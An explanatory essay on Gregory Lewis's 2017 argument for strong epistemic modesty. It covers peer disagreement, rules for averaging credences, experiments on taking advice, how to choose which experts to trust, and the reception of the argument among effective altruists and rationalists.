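# Gregory Lewis's "In defence of epistemic modesty" and the effective altruist case for deference

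## What Lewis claimed in 2017 and what he was responding to

Epistemic modesty is the practice of taking into account what other people believe, and how reliable they are, when forming your own beliefs. Gregory Lewis argued for a very strong form of it in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2017. He claimed that on almost every question, people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, even when the arguments seem to them to point the other way. The essay is the first post listed on the Forum's *Epistemic deference* page. Deference means adopting another person's view, or moving toward it, because that person holds it rather than because of their reasons.

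Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who look for ways to help others as much as possible with the money and time available. It overlaps with the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong and studies how to reason more accurately. Members of both hold opinions on far more subjects than they could master, so they constantly have to decide how much to trust their own judgment against that of specialists. Lewis was then researching global catastrophic biological risks, such as extreme pandemics. He thought the field was so little studied that it was "pre-paradigmatic", which left him few experts to follow.

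### The thesis

Lewis began with a mother who is sure that Google's share price is about to crash and plans to short the shares, or bet that they will fall. Her credence in the crash, meaning how probable she thinks it is on a scale from 0 to 1, might be 0.9. Her family tells her that the hedge funds on the other side of her bet have better information and more computers, and that most day traders make little money, though nobody hears about the ones who went bust. Or they just point out that everyone else in the family thinks the plan is a bad idea. The family could instead have given object-level reasons, which are evidence and arguments about the question itself, such as Google's earnings or its competitors.

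This argument concerns how likely the mother is to be right, given the population she belongs to. It doesn't directly address whether Google is overvalued. Reasoning this way is one form of taking an outside view, which means judging a claim by the kind of case it is or the kind of person who believes it. An outside view need not involve deference. For example, the record of day traders counts against her plan whatever anyone thinks of Google.

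An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a given question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely. Another amateur with a hunch about Google is the mother's peer. A hedge fund analyst is her superior on share prices, but probably not on which music helps her concentrate. Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), list eight factors that affect how well placed someone is to answer a question, including ability, evidence, time spent and bias. On their account, two people can differ on all of these and still be peers if the differences cancel out. Some philosophers use a stricter definition. Thomas Kelly (2006) traces the term to Gary Gutting, who used it in 1982 for people alike in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty. Kelly added that peers must also have seen the same evidence and arguments.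 Almost no two people would meet that definition, so a rule meant for daily use needs the looser one.

Lewis wrote that in virtually all cases, the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors should dominate your credence. Your own convictions should count "no more heavily in the balance than that of one other epistemic peer". This rule applies to your all-things-considered credence, the one you reach after counting other people's opinions, and not to your impression, the credence that the evidence seems to you to support before you count them. Under this rule, the mother can still find her case against Google persuasive, but she should not believe it to degree 0.9 or bet on it.

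Lewis offered a rough procedure for following the rule. You first identify the expert class, the people best placed to answer the question, such as economists for a question about the minimum wage. Whatever your own impression of the arguments, you then believe the experts' answer if they converge on one, and have little confidence in any answer if they are divided.

### How strong, and in what sense

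Almost everyone accepts some modesty. If you think the bins go out on Thursday but see every neighbour's bin at the kerb on Tuesday morning, you have a reason to doubt your memory, and perhaps enough reason to put your own bin out too. If it seems to you that the chain of reactions that clots blood could not have evolved, biologists' near-unanimous acceptance of evolution is evidence against your impression. In these weak forms of modesty, other people's beliefs are one piece of evidence among several. Lewis argues for strong modesty, the view that they are nearly all the evidence that matters.

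He also separated modesty in theory, the claim that facts about who believes what should in principle influence your credences, from modesty in practice, the claim that you should actually use such facts when you form your credences. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. One commenter took almost exactly this position, agreeing that you should give equal weight to a peer whose honesty and independence you have verified, but adding that such peers are rare in real life. Another pointed out that the thesis combines a principle about how to treat peers with a factual claim that most people can reliably find some, so someone who believed they had no peers could accept the principle and ignore everybody. Lewis expected most of the dispute to be about modesty in practice, where he required strong modesty to do better than even slightly weaker forms in circumstances chosen to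 be hard for it.

The words "virtually all" allow for exceptions. People don't need experts to tell them that their desk is yellow, and they know best which diet eased their own back pain. Lewis also allowed for questions that nobody else has studied. He had estimated how much ill health a doctor averts over a career, and thought he might be the world's leading expert on the question for lack of competitors. He still tried to imagine how a crowd of equally reasonable people would judge his estimate. He lowered his confidence because an expert could probably have applied his statistical methods better, and because reasonable people often distrust such methods. He thought such questions were a very small minority of those he had views on.

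### Beckstead's elite common sense

Lewis cited a weaker, related view from within his own circle. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had your evidence. Beckstead called an impartial blend of such people's standards of reasoning "elite common sense". It serves as a prior, so you start with the coalition's opinion if you know nothing unusual about a question, then update in ways its members would approve as you learn more. He suggested that the coalition should be roughly the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. He wanted to
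 choose members by signs of trustworthiness that many people would accept, because the thinkers who most impress you personally are likely to share your blind spots.

Beckstead's rule leaves more room for dissent than Lewis's. You may disagree with the coalition whenever you think its members would come to agree with you if they saw your evidence, and Beckstead presented the rule as a practical guideline, open to exceptions. Lewis's position is close to this when someone has new evidence. He advised forecasting what the experts would conclude once they had it, with a discount for your fondness for your own discoveries. The two differ more over evidence that everyone has already seen. Beckstead would still have you ask how trustworthy people would reason about it, and he was ready to limit the rule's scope where it worked badly. Lewis counted your own reading of such evidence as one opinion,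 outweighed by those of experts who have studied it for years.

### The equal weight view in philosophy

Philosophers had been debating a similar principle, the equal weight view, for about a decade, and Lewis acknowledged in a footnote that much of his argument followed theirs. The equal weight view holds that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Frances and Matheson break it into three claims: a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you have made a mistake, that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right, and you may discount the peer's opinion only on grounds independent of the dispute.

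The standard illustration comes from David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Each should now think the two answers are about equally likely. Neither should settle on $44, because they should compromise on how likely each answer is, not on the amount. One friend may discount the other's answer because the other has drunk too much, but not because the answer is wrong, since that is what they disagree about.

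The view's defenders include Christensen, Richard Feldman, Adam Elga and Matheson. Its opponents disagree about what is wrong with it. Peter van Inwagen argued that a person may have an insight they cannot communicate, so a peer's dissent need not show any error. Jennifer Lackey accepted the verdict on the restaurant bill but did not extend it to every case. She held that if a colleague denies that two and two make four, you should keep your belief and think less of the colleague's arithmetic. Kelly at first argued that whoever has read the evidence correctly may stand firm. By Kelly (2010), he had moved to a middle view, on which the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count.

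In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) described an unwelcome consequence of the equal weight view before defending it. If you have 99 peers on some question, your own careful thinking counts for one part in a hundred, and you might as well form your opinions by sending out a poll. Lewis's advice is more or less to accept this consequence. The view also seems to require suspending judgement on almost everything that intelligent friends disagree about. Elga thought that would be absurd, and argued that the view does not require it. Lewis's procedure for cases where experts are divided comes much closer to accepting this requirement. He therefore asked for more modesty in daily life than Elga, one of the equal weight view's best-known defenders, and he admitted that views like his were in the minority among epistemologists. Both Lewis and Elga needed an argument for averaging, which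 is a separate question from how widely to apply it.

### His complaint about his own community

Lewis ended by discussing effective altruists and rationalists. He wrote that even if he was wrong about the ideal strength of modesty, he was highly confident that both communities had too little of it.

Lewis's first complaint was that community members were arrogant toward outside experts. They would announce the solution to some famously hard problem, and further discussion would show that they did not understand the basics well and were repeating points already better made in the literature. He said he saw this constantly on topics including free will, macroeconomics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Work that the community admired as groundbreaking often struck specialists as rudimentary. Lewis argued that when specialists in several unrelated fields each report this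 about the work that touches their own, one should start to suspect the work in general.

Inside the community he saw the reverse. People showed "fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders, so everyone converged on one eccentric and overconfident view. This lost even the new ideas that a crowd of overconfident eccentrics, each pushing a pet theory, might have produced. The two criticisms are compatible because strong modesty allows deference, and Lewis objected that people deferred to the wrong group. They overrated the gap between their own leading figures and other experts, and underrated how many years an intelligent amateur needs to have something useful to add. He recommended specialisation, with fewer dilettantes and more people who know one thing deeply.

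It is hard to say how much of this was true, because Lewis was reluctant to cite specific examples. One reader asked for five, and another replied that his account did not match their own conversations with physicists. When pressed in the comments, Lewis gave the example of work on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a rationalist research group. He reported that academic decision theorists who had come across it were lukewarm at best. He was relying on a handful of reactions and had not assessed the work himself, because he was not a decision theorist. A defender of the institute answered that its two newest papers made the case much better than the older ones.

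One commenter challenged the charge of obeisance more directly, asking which beliefs had supposedly benefited from all this deference. To the commenter, the movement seemed to agree on too little for the charge to fit. Even utilitarianism, the moral theory most associated with it, had prominent critics among its leading figures, and people commonly described effective altruists as combative. The commenter did sometimes see excessive deference within particular cliques, toward people respected there, but no convergence on a single view. Someone else added that the movement attracts utilitarians to begin with. People who joined because they already agreed would look from outside much like people who defer, and neither Lewis nor his critics had data that could distinguish the two.

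### Publication and reception

On 28 October, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, began serialising *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book on much the same subject as Lewis's essay. The essay appeared less than a day later. In the book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky promised to refute a view he called modesty, which he saw gaining ground among his friends. He followed it on 14 November with a chapter titled "Against Modest Epistemology". Lewis never names the book, and he thanks ten people for discussion and criticism, which suggests that he wrote most of the essay before the first chapter appeared.

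Lewis's thesis was also not quite the one Yudkowsky was criticising. Yudkowsky used "modesty" for a diverse set of positions, and his extreme example was the software developer Hal Finney, who by default adopted the average opinion of humanity. Lewis would have weighted people by their reliability. A commenter who had encouraged Lewis to post the essay on LessWrong too, because the timing was so good, worried when it appeared there that readers would confuse the two views. That autumn, Yudkowsky's book also prompted the blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017), whose author discovered only after finishing it that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

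Lewis posted on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, a name he chose in self-effacement, after the character in Plato who is rude, argues badly and loses to Socrates. A moderator changed their mind four or five times about whether to feature the essay on the site. They wrote that the arguments seemed solid, but that reading them felt like being recruited to one side of a public dispute, whereas the best writing on the site helps readers understand something. The essay was also very long, and the moderator strongly disagreed with its philosophy. But they suspected that this disagreement was biasing their judgement, and in the end they featured the essay.

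The essay's length remained an obstacle for later readers. In May 2023 a Forum user named Luise posted a distillation that left out most of the mathematics and reduced the essay to two claims, that people should follow the experts over their own favoured view and that effective altruists and rationalists in particular do this too little. Lewis commented on a draft of the distillation. Luise warned that the second claim was more than five years old and asked whether Lewis still believed it.

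## The case for averaging your view with those of your peers

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are perfect epistemic peers, and they have argued for so long that each knows every consideration the other relies on. Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that the tree is an oak, and Beatrice has a credence of 0.4. Lewis argued that both should move to 0.6, and he built much of his case for strong modesty on this example.

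### The symmetry argument

Lewis first asks what an outsider, Oliver, should think. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows both credences and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. If they have the same argument about thousands more trees, Lewis expects Oliver to make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them.

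Adam knows everything that Oliver knows. He also knows that the shape of the leaves persuades him and doesn't persuade Beatrice, but he can't tell from this which of them has misjudged the leaves. The right credence on a body of evidence shouldn't depend on who is assessing it, so Adam and Beatrice should agree. Each is as likely as the other to be further from the truth, so they should both adopt a credence midway between their initial ones.

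Lewis thought the answer would be the same if they had never discussed the tree and had only heard each other's credences. Adam might then have evidence that Beatrice lacks, but he has no grounds for thinking this more likely than the reverse. Hidden bias doesn't change the answer either. Suppose Adam's credences run 0.4 too high. Anyone who knows this can correct for it. If nobody knows, Beatrice would do better by keeping her own credence of 0.4, but only by luck, because as far as she can tell the bias could just as easily be hers.

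Lewis argued that the average already includes Adam's own reasons, because his 0.8 summarises what he makes of the leaves. Adam might want to go up a little from 0.6 because the leaves really do look like oak leaves to him, but that would count them twice. If he goes up to 0.7, he in effect gives his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's, although he accepts that she is just as reliable.

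Lewis also made the point with a bet. Oliver could give Beatrice 45p for a ticket that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, sell it to Adam for 75p, and keep 30p whatever the tree turns out to be. But Adam and Beatrice could prevent this by agreeing on any number, including 0.8, so the argument for the middle has to rest on accuracy.

### How much accuracy averaging buys

A common way to score a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, so picking one of them at random gives an expected error of 0.20. The average of their credences, 0.6, has an error of 0.16. If the tree isn't an oak, Adam's error is 0.64 and Beatrice's is 0.16, so a random pick has an expected error of 0.40, while the average has an error of 0.36. In both cases, averaging gives an error 0.04 lower than the expected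 error of a random pick.

Even with this guarantee, Adam beats the average if the tree is an oak, and Beatrice beats it if it isn't. The calculation also doesn't show that 0.6 is the best number. If, over many trees on which one peer said 0.8 and the other 0.4, 73% turned out to be oaks, Oliver would do better by saying 0.73.

Lewis extended the argument from pairs to crowds. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average usually beats nearly every individual guess. If the guesses are independent and scatter around the true number with a typical error of s, the average of n guesses has a typical error of s divided by the square root of n, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the error by a factor of ten. He expected averaging credences to reduce error similarly.

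However, people who read the same books and make the same mistakes are not independent. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average becomes s × √(r + (1 − r)/n). With s = 0.2 and n = 100, this is 0.02 if r = 0, but about 0.14 if r = 0.5. Adding more people would hardly help in the second case, because the error can never fall below s × √r, which is also about 0.14. The average of a hundred people with errors this closely related is about as accurate as the average of two independent people. It is still more accurate than one person's view, which has a typical error of 0.2, so the correlation mainly limits how confident you can be in a consensus.

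One commenter on LessWrong questioned a deeper assumption, that people's credences centre on the value an ideal reasoner would reach with all the relevant information. The commenter agreed that modesty follows if this is true, but thought Lewis spent most of the essay on the assumption's consequences and little on defending it. The closest the essay comes to defending it is a fable about a population of ideal observers who all hold the correct credence, then lose some of their information and judgement overnight and pick up various biases. They wake up with scattered opinions and no memory of what they used to think. To recover the correct credence, they should look at how their opinions are distributed, correct for any group with a visible bias, and check whether the least damaged among them lean one way.

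The fable illustrates the assumption more than it supports it. If the night's damage had pushed everybody 0.2 too high, the distribution would not reveal it. But an observer who ignored the others would be no better off, because they went through the same night. A shared bias is a reason to depart from the average view only if you have grounds for thinking you escaped it, which depends on how well you can compare other people's reliability with your own.

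### Rules other than the straight average

In a footnote, Lewis conceded that straight averaging "doesn't quite work as a peer update rule". He expected a more precise account to produce effectively the same results, perhaps by approximately splitting the difference, and asked readers to take this on trust.

Lewis himself gave a counterexample to averaging, which comes from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, then tells you how the first one landed and tells another person how the second one landed. You each state the probability that both are heads. You hear "heads" and say 1/2, and so does the other person. The average is 1/2, but you can now both be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had heard "tails" would have said 0.

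Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) list more defects of averaging in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, including that the result depends on the order in which you meet people. If your credence is 0.3 and you meet a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8, averaging each time takes you to 0.4 and then 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end at 0.525, and if you meet them together, at 0.533. You could avoid this by averaging over everyone you have ever consulted, but you would have to remember how many people had contributed to each of your beliefs.

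Averaging also cannot make anyone more confident than the most confident person already was, even when everyone agrees. David Christensen described a doctor who is 0.97 confident of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague reaches the same dose with 0.96 confidence. This should make the doctor more confident, but averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965.

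Easwaran and colleagues proposed a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If two peers have credences p and q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This amounts to multiplying their odds. Adam's 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, so the product is 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73. The rule treats the two people identically, so it is a version of the equal weight view that doesn't involve averaging.

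Upco is a shortcut for Bayesian updating, in which you treat a peer's credence as evidence and ask how much more likely you would be to hear it if the claim were true than if it were false. The full calculation requires a prior opinion about every credence the peer might report, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Upco gives the same answer if you assume that your chance of hearing a credence of q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) also interprets Upco, for opinions about objective chances, as in effect adding the other person's evidence to your own.

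That is also Upco's weakness, because the other person's evidence may be evidence you already have. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of two people who each think a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Upco multiplies their odds of 1 to 5 and gets 1 to 25. Easwaran and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested adjusting the rule for what the peers have in common. In the die case, dividing by the shared odds of 1 to 5 brings the answer back to 1/6.

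| Case | Credences | Average | Upco | What the case calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak tree | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 | Depends on how much evidence they share |
| Two doctors | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 | More than 0.97 |
| Fair die | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/26 | 1/6 |
| Finney's coins | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Neither rule solves Finney's puzzle, which requires working out what each report reveals. In the original oak dispute, Adam and Beatrice have shared all their considerations, so plain Upco would count the evidence from the same leaves twice, and 0.6 looks more reasonable than 0.73. If they had examined different features of the tree, 0.73 would look more reasonable.

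Lewis was therefore too hopeful that a better rule would give effectively the same results. Suppose your own credence is 0.2 and ten peers each hold a credence of 2/3. The average of all eleven is about 0.62, while Upco gives more than 0.99. But both rules give your own opinion very little influence, and a later commenter on the essay pointed out that Upco supports strong modesty for this reason. The choice of rule matters more for how confident the group should be, which depends on how much of their evidence is separate.

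### Copying, and keeping two credences

Modest people can also distort one another's averages. In Lewis's example, Beatrice follows his advice and averages her impression of 0.4 with Adam's 0.8 to get 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie then looks at the tree and forms an impression of 0.4. He averages this with the 0.8 he hears from Adam and the 0.6 he hears from Beatrice, and gets 0.6. The average of the three original impressions is about 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted Adam one and a half times, since half of Beatrice's number was Adam's opinion.

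In a larger group, the same mistake could produce a consensus that most members would reject if they judged the evidence for themselves. A LessWrong commenter added that this can happen even if everyone does the arithmetic correctly. The risk is greatest when people move towards a consensus that doesn't move towards them, and others then count their revised opinions as new support for it.

Lewis's remedy was to keep one's impression separate from one's all-things-considered credence. Beatrice can say that her own impression gives a 0.4 chance that the tree is an oak, but that her credence after hearing from Adam is 0.6. Charlie then knows to use the 0.4. It is usually more helpful to publish the impression, even though one should act on the all-things-considered credence.

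An impression in this sense can be more than a first reaction. One commenter distinguished the output of your own model of a question from the credence you reach after allowing for errors in the model and for how similar cases turned out. You form both before counting your peers' opinions, but the second is more useful to share because it includes everything you know apart from those opinions.

Claire Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, considered the distinction between one's own impression and one's deferential view essential, and thought Lewis's essay underplayed it. Most reasonable people Zabel knew had never explicitly made the distinction. Zabel thought it best to state both numbers, next best to state only the impression, and worst to state only the deferential number, and worried that calls for modesty would push people towards the worst option. Lewis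 accepted that this could happen but thought the harm would usually be small, because most people are not very modest and people typically use modesty to weigh up large groups of experts. That may be true of the wider world, but it is less reassuring about his own community, where he had complained that people deferred heavily to a few leaders.

Another commenter observed that someone who publishes only their impression but acts on a different credence will seem either insincere or bad at following their own beliefs. The commenter concluded that people would always have to report both.

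### Who gathers the evidence

Lewis acknowledged that modesty could be parasitic, since modest people can rely on experts' conclusions without producing evidence or ideas of their own. If everyone deferred, nobody would examine the evidence directly. He compared the problem to index funds, which work only because other investors do the research that sets share prices.

Lewis's answer again used the two credences. A researcher can believe that the experts are probably right and still spend years building the case that they are wrong. Any one dissenter will probably fail, but many dissenters together have a good chance of finding something. Lewis quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who described himself as a worker ant nudging macroeconomics towards the truth by reaching conclusions independently of the consensus. Sumner added that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus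 policy rather than his own.

Lewis wasn't sure that many people could live by epistemic modesty. Eccentric views seem common among geniuses, and perhaps people need to be overconfident to do the best science. In that case, he suggested, a community could let overconfident people search for new ideas and rely on better-calibrated people to judge those ideas.

Keeping two credences lets a person defer and still investigate, but it doesn't give them a reason to investigate. Forming an impression worth having can take years, and a person who only wants accurate beliefs can wait for somebody else to do it. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) described evolutionary models of this trade-off in *Social information use and social information waste*. Copying works well when most people explore for themselves, because it saves effort and there is plenty of good information to copy. Its advantage shrinks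 as copiers become more common, until neither strategy does better than the other.

A commenter on the essay reported similar results from unpublished simulations. In these, people guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a blend of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the true weight. Individual guesses were most accurate when the crowd's average made up about 78% of everyone's blend, though this may not hold over very long periods. But whenever the group deferred less than that, any one person did better by just copying the average, so each had an incentive to contribute less of their own observation than the group needed.

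The commenter warned that the results depended on the model's assumptions, so the 78% figure shouldn't carry much weight. The model assumes, for example, that people announce only the blended guess. If they announced their own observations instead, the crowd could average those directly, and copying would do no damage as long as people kept observing.

### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists have studied how much people average their estimates with those of others in practice. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something like the height of Mount Everest, sees another participant's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the participant moves, from 0 if they ignore the other estimate to 1 if they adopt it. If there is no sign that one of the two knows more, the recommended weight is 0.5.

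People generally move less than that. Morin and colleagues reviewed five kinds of experiment and counted 45 studies in which adults underused information from others and four in which they overused it, though the counts vary slightly with how one classifies ambiguous cases. All 40 of the advice-taking experiments they tabulated had at least one condition with a weight below 0.5. A later analysis pooled 129 data sets and found an average weight of 0.39, or 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good. In one experiment where participants chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, 20 of 55 never looked at free information about other people's choices, although following it would have improved their decisions.

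These studies often take equal weighting as the standard of good reasoning, so they can't independently prove it correct. But some also measured rewards. In experiments where participants took turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from, people lost a lot by relying on their own information and almost nothing by following others.

Participants also gave too much weight to another person's estimate when the experimenters falsely told them it was their own, so people don't favour their own estimates only because they know the reasons behind them. The participants favoured the estimate because they thought it was theirs, which is close to the error that the symmetry argument is meant to rule out.

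Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, designed a task with a clearer standard. Participants estimated annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements, then received an estimate from a simulated adviser with its own measurements. When both had the same number of equally precise measurements, the best weight to give the advice was exactly 0.5. German and Chinese participants both underused the advice, but the Chinese participants did so less because they averaged more often. Both groups also gave some weight to advice based on no measurements. So part of people's difficulty is telling good advice from bad, which a general instruction to defer more wouldn't fix.

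People also use different strategies that the average weight does not show. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. People most often compromised and seldom adopted advice completely, but in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised.

Some of this resistance may be sensible. According to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, participants would earn more by taking more advice, but they also live in a world where trusting too easily can do great harm. Morin and colleagues were less inclined to attribute the resistance to the artificial setting, because several of the tasks closely resemble ordinary ones, such as revising a forecast after hearing a second opinion. The experiments fit Lewis's belief that most people are too immodest,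 at least on questions with checkable answers, but they don't test his claim about effective altruists.

Experiments also support Lewis's warning about copying. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports that groups do better when members vote independently first and then revise, but worse when members see earlier votes before casting their own. In the sessions that Frey and van de Rijt tabulate in *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"*, the majority was right on more questions when people voted independently, except for one tie. On 6 March 2017, for example, independent majorities were right on 24 of 25 questions, compared with 17 when people could see earlier answers.

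*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, reports that individual votes became more accurate on average even as majorities went wrong more often. The researchers also ran an online version in which 100 people answered the same question in sequence. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. When the first few people got a hard question wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 had answered.

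## Choosing which experts to trust and when to disagree with them

Averaging with your peers only helps if you know who they are. Lewis thought that on most serious questions there are also people who know far more than you do, so he recommended following the experts where they agree and doubting every answer where they don't. He compared an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds almost nothing once you have read the clock.

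### Tests for a would-be dissenter

Lewis cited a poll of 38 economists in the US who were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage costs low-skilled workers jobs, and who leaned in favour of it overall. Someone who has just taken an introductory economics course may think they have a decisive argument against a minimum wage, which is that a firm will dismiss any worker whose labour is worth less to it than the legal minimum, leaving both worse off. But economists teach that course, so those polled probably know something the student doesn't.

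A student who had read about a subject for a few months would still know far less than the specialists, so an onlooker would learn almost nothing from hearing which side the student had taken. Lewis applied the same reasoning to professionals. In his view, a macroeconomist's peers are other macroeconomists, and even the world's leading authority should give some weight to lesser experts.

The student might instead argue that economists are ideologically biased. Lewis would ask how the student is any better. Amateurs have political views too, and they lack the economists' other advantages. Evidence that economists predict badly helps the student's case only if the student predicts better. Even if only the experts are biased, the bias may be too small to outweigh their knowledge. For example, drug companies want favourable trial results whether or not a drug works, but such results are easier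 to get when it does.

If you discredit one profession, you may also find that you should defer to another group instead. If academic philosophers are too compromised to trust about consciousness, the real experts may be intelligent outsiders who have thought hard about it, and they may not share your view either. Lewis was most suspicious of criticisms so general that they left the critic with no peers, because most cranks dismiss experts in a similar way.

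New evidence is a better reason to dissent. Suppose the student obtains payroll records that no economist has seen. Lewis's test is for the student to publish them. If economists change their minds, the records were as strong as the student thought. If economists barely change their views, the student should give the records less weight, because insisting that they are decisive after economists have read them repeats the mistake of the introductory argument. Lewis also described a bet that could settle such cases sooner. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work, and the sceptic pays the fee only if the expert is largely persuaded.

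One difficulty is that people who publish evidence can't easily tell whether experts are ignoring good evidence or rightly dismissing bad evidence. Bad evidence is probably far more common, so the test should work well on average. It works less well in fields where experts have some known reason not to listen.

### Five difficult credences

Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the essay with Lewis, encouraged him to give numbers for some hard cases. Shulman suspected that Lewis would either arrive at absurd credences or quietly abandon strong modesty.

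| Claim | Credence given by Lewis | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some very capable people believe |
| People have free will that is incompatible with determinism | 0.1 | A sizeable minority of philosophers and other intelligent people accept it |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is one of many possible forms of theism, and historians and similar experts weigh against the claim |
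| Cold fusion, or nuclear fusion near room temperature, has occurred | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters seem much less reliable |
| Extrasensory perception is real | 0.000001 | Scientists reject it almost as one, and its researchers have a bad record of prediction |

None of these numbers is obviously absurd, but the smallest are hard to justify by deference alone. To put the odds against extrasensory perception at a million to one because scientists reject it, you would need to think that such a consensus is wrong less than once in a million cases, and nobody has checked that many. One commenter also thought the probability was too low because the term covers several distinct phenomena, and only one of them has to be real.

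Lewis may still have relied on his own judgement. Most people believe in God, but he largely discounted them because they did not form the belief independently. Most philosophers are atheists, yet most philosophers of religion, who have spent longest on the arguments, are theists. He discounted these specialists too, because believers are more likely to enter the field. Both discounts seem reasonable, and neither requires an argument about whether God exists. But Lewis had to estimate their size himself, and a person following the same method could have ended up with a probability of 0.02 or 0.4. He acknowledged that considerations like these leave plenty of room to fudge the answer.

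Shulman also suggested that someone with a credence of 0.1 in theism should perhaps behave differently, for example by researching theology in the hope of finding a way to produce infinite value. Lewis again appealed to consensus, replying that virtually no theists recommend this, so it is probably not what one should do even if God exists.

### When expert classes conflict

In the early 1940s, explosives experts would generally have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb, would have said they were. To know whom to believe, you have to decide whether the question is about explosives or physics, which is difficult unless you know something about how the bomb would work.

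Lewis suggested checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both has decided. The American and German governments both acted as though the physicists were right. Both checks are good in principle, but the work was secret, so few people at the time could have used them.

His fallback was to work out for yourself which considerations bear on a question, and then take the experts' word on each. For example, some astronomers thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it required, but they had no expertise on whether a rocket could produce it. Someone who separated these two questions would have known to ask the rocket scientists about the second. Similarly, a commenter on Lewis's essay suggested accepting economists' consensus about a policy's effects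 but asking ethicists or political philosophers how good or bad those effects are.

This limits how much error your own opinions can cause, but your answer can still depend on how you divide up the question. Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps, and experts give each a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 0.33, but someone who overlooks two of the steps would get about 0.51, even if they defer to experts on the other three. Lewis gave the example of a Christian apologist who agrees with scientists that Jesus did not rise naturally, but says the real question is whether he rose supernaturally, and that the right experts on this are philosophers of religion.

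Choosing an expert class brings back some of the judgement that modesty was meant to replace. Lewis accepted that you need some initial beliefs about who is reliable and which subjects they know. He compared this to science, where people now rely on instruments for most measurements but first had to rely on their senses. Shulman thought the problem went further, because deciding who is your peer or superior often requires studying the question itself. Hardly anyone would dispute that economists are the people to ask about the effects of a minimum wage, but the answer you get on the existence of God depends almost entirely on which experts you choose. So modesty saves the most effort on questions where people already agree about whom to trust.

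### Yudkowsky's case for judging institutions

Yudkowsky was willing to defer completely where he thought a system produced accurate answers, and his example in *Inadequacy and Modesty* was the stock market. Firms pay physicists and programmers large sums to price shares correctly, traders soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. So if you think you have found a mispriced share, he argued, you should doubt yourself, just as you should doubt a $20 bill that has apparently lain for hours on the floor of a busy station.

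He thought few other institutions worked this well, and gave three main reasons. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. People who know the answer may be unable to prove it to the decision-makers. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can change alone, as when buyers and sellers stay on a poor classified-ads site because each group needs to be where the other is.

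Yudkowsky's most serious example concerned babies who need intravenous feeding. He cited a trial in which 18 of 49 babies given a soybean-oil formula died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 given a fish-oil formula. Yet as late as 2012, only one American hospital could provide the fish-oil formula, and that hospital could not legally sell it across state lines. He argued that nobody wanted babies to die, but the people who could have changed the system had little incentive to do so.

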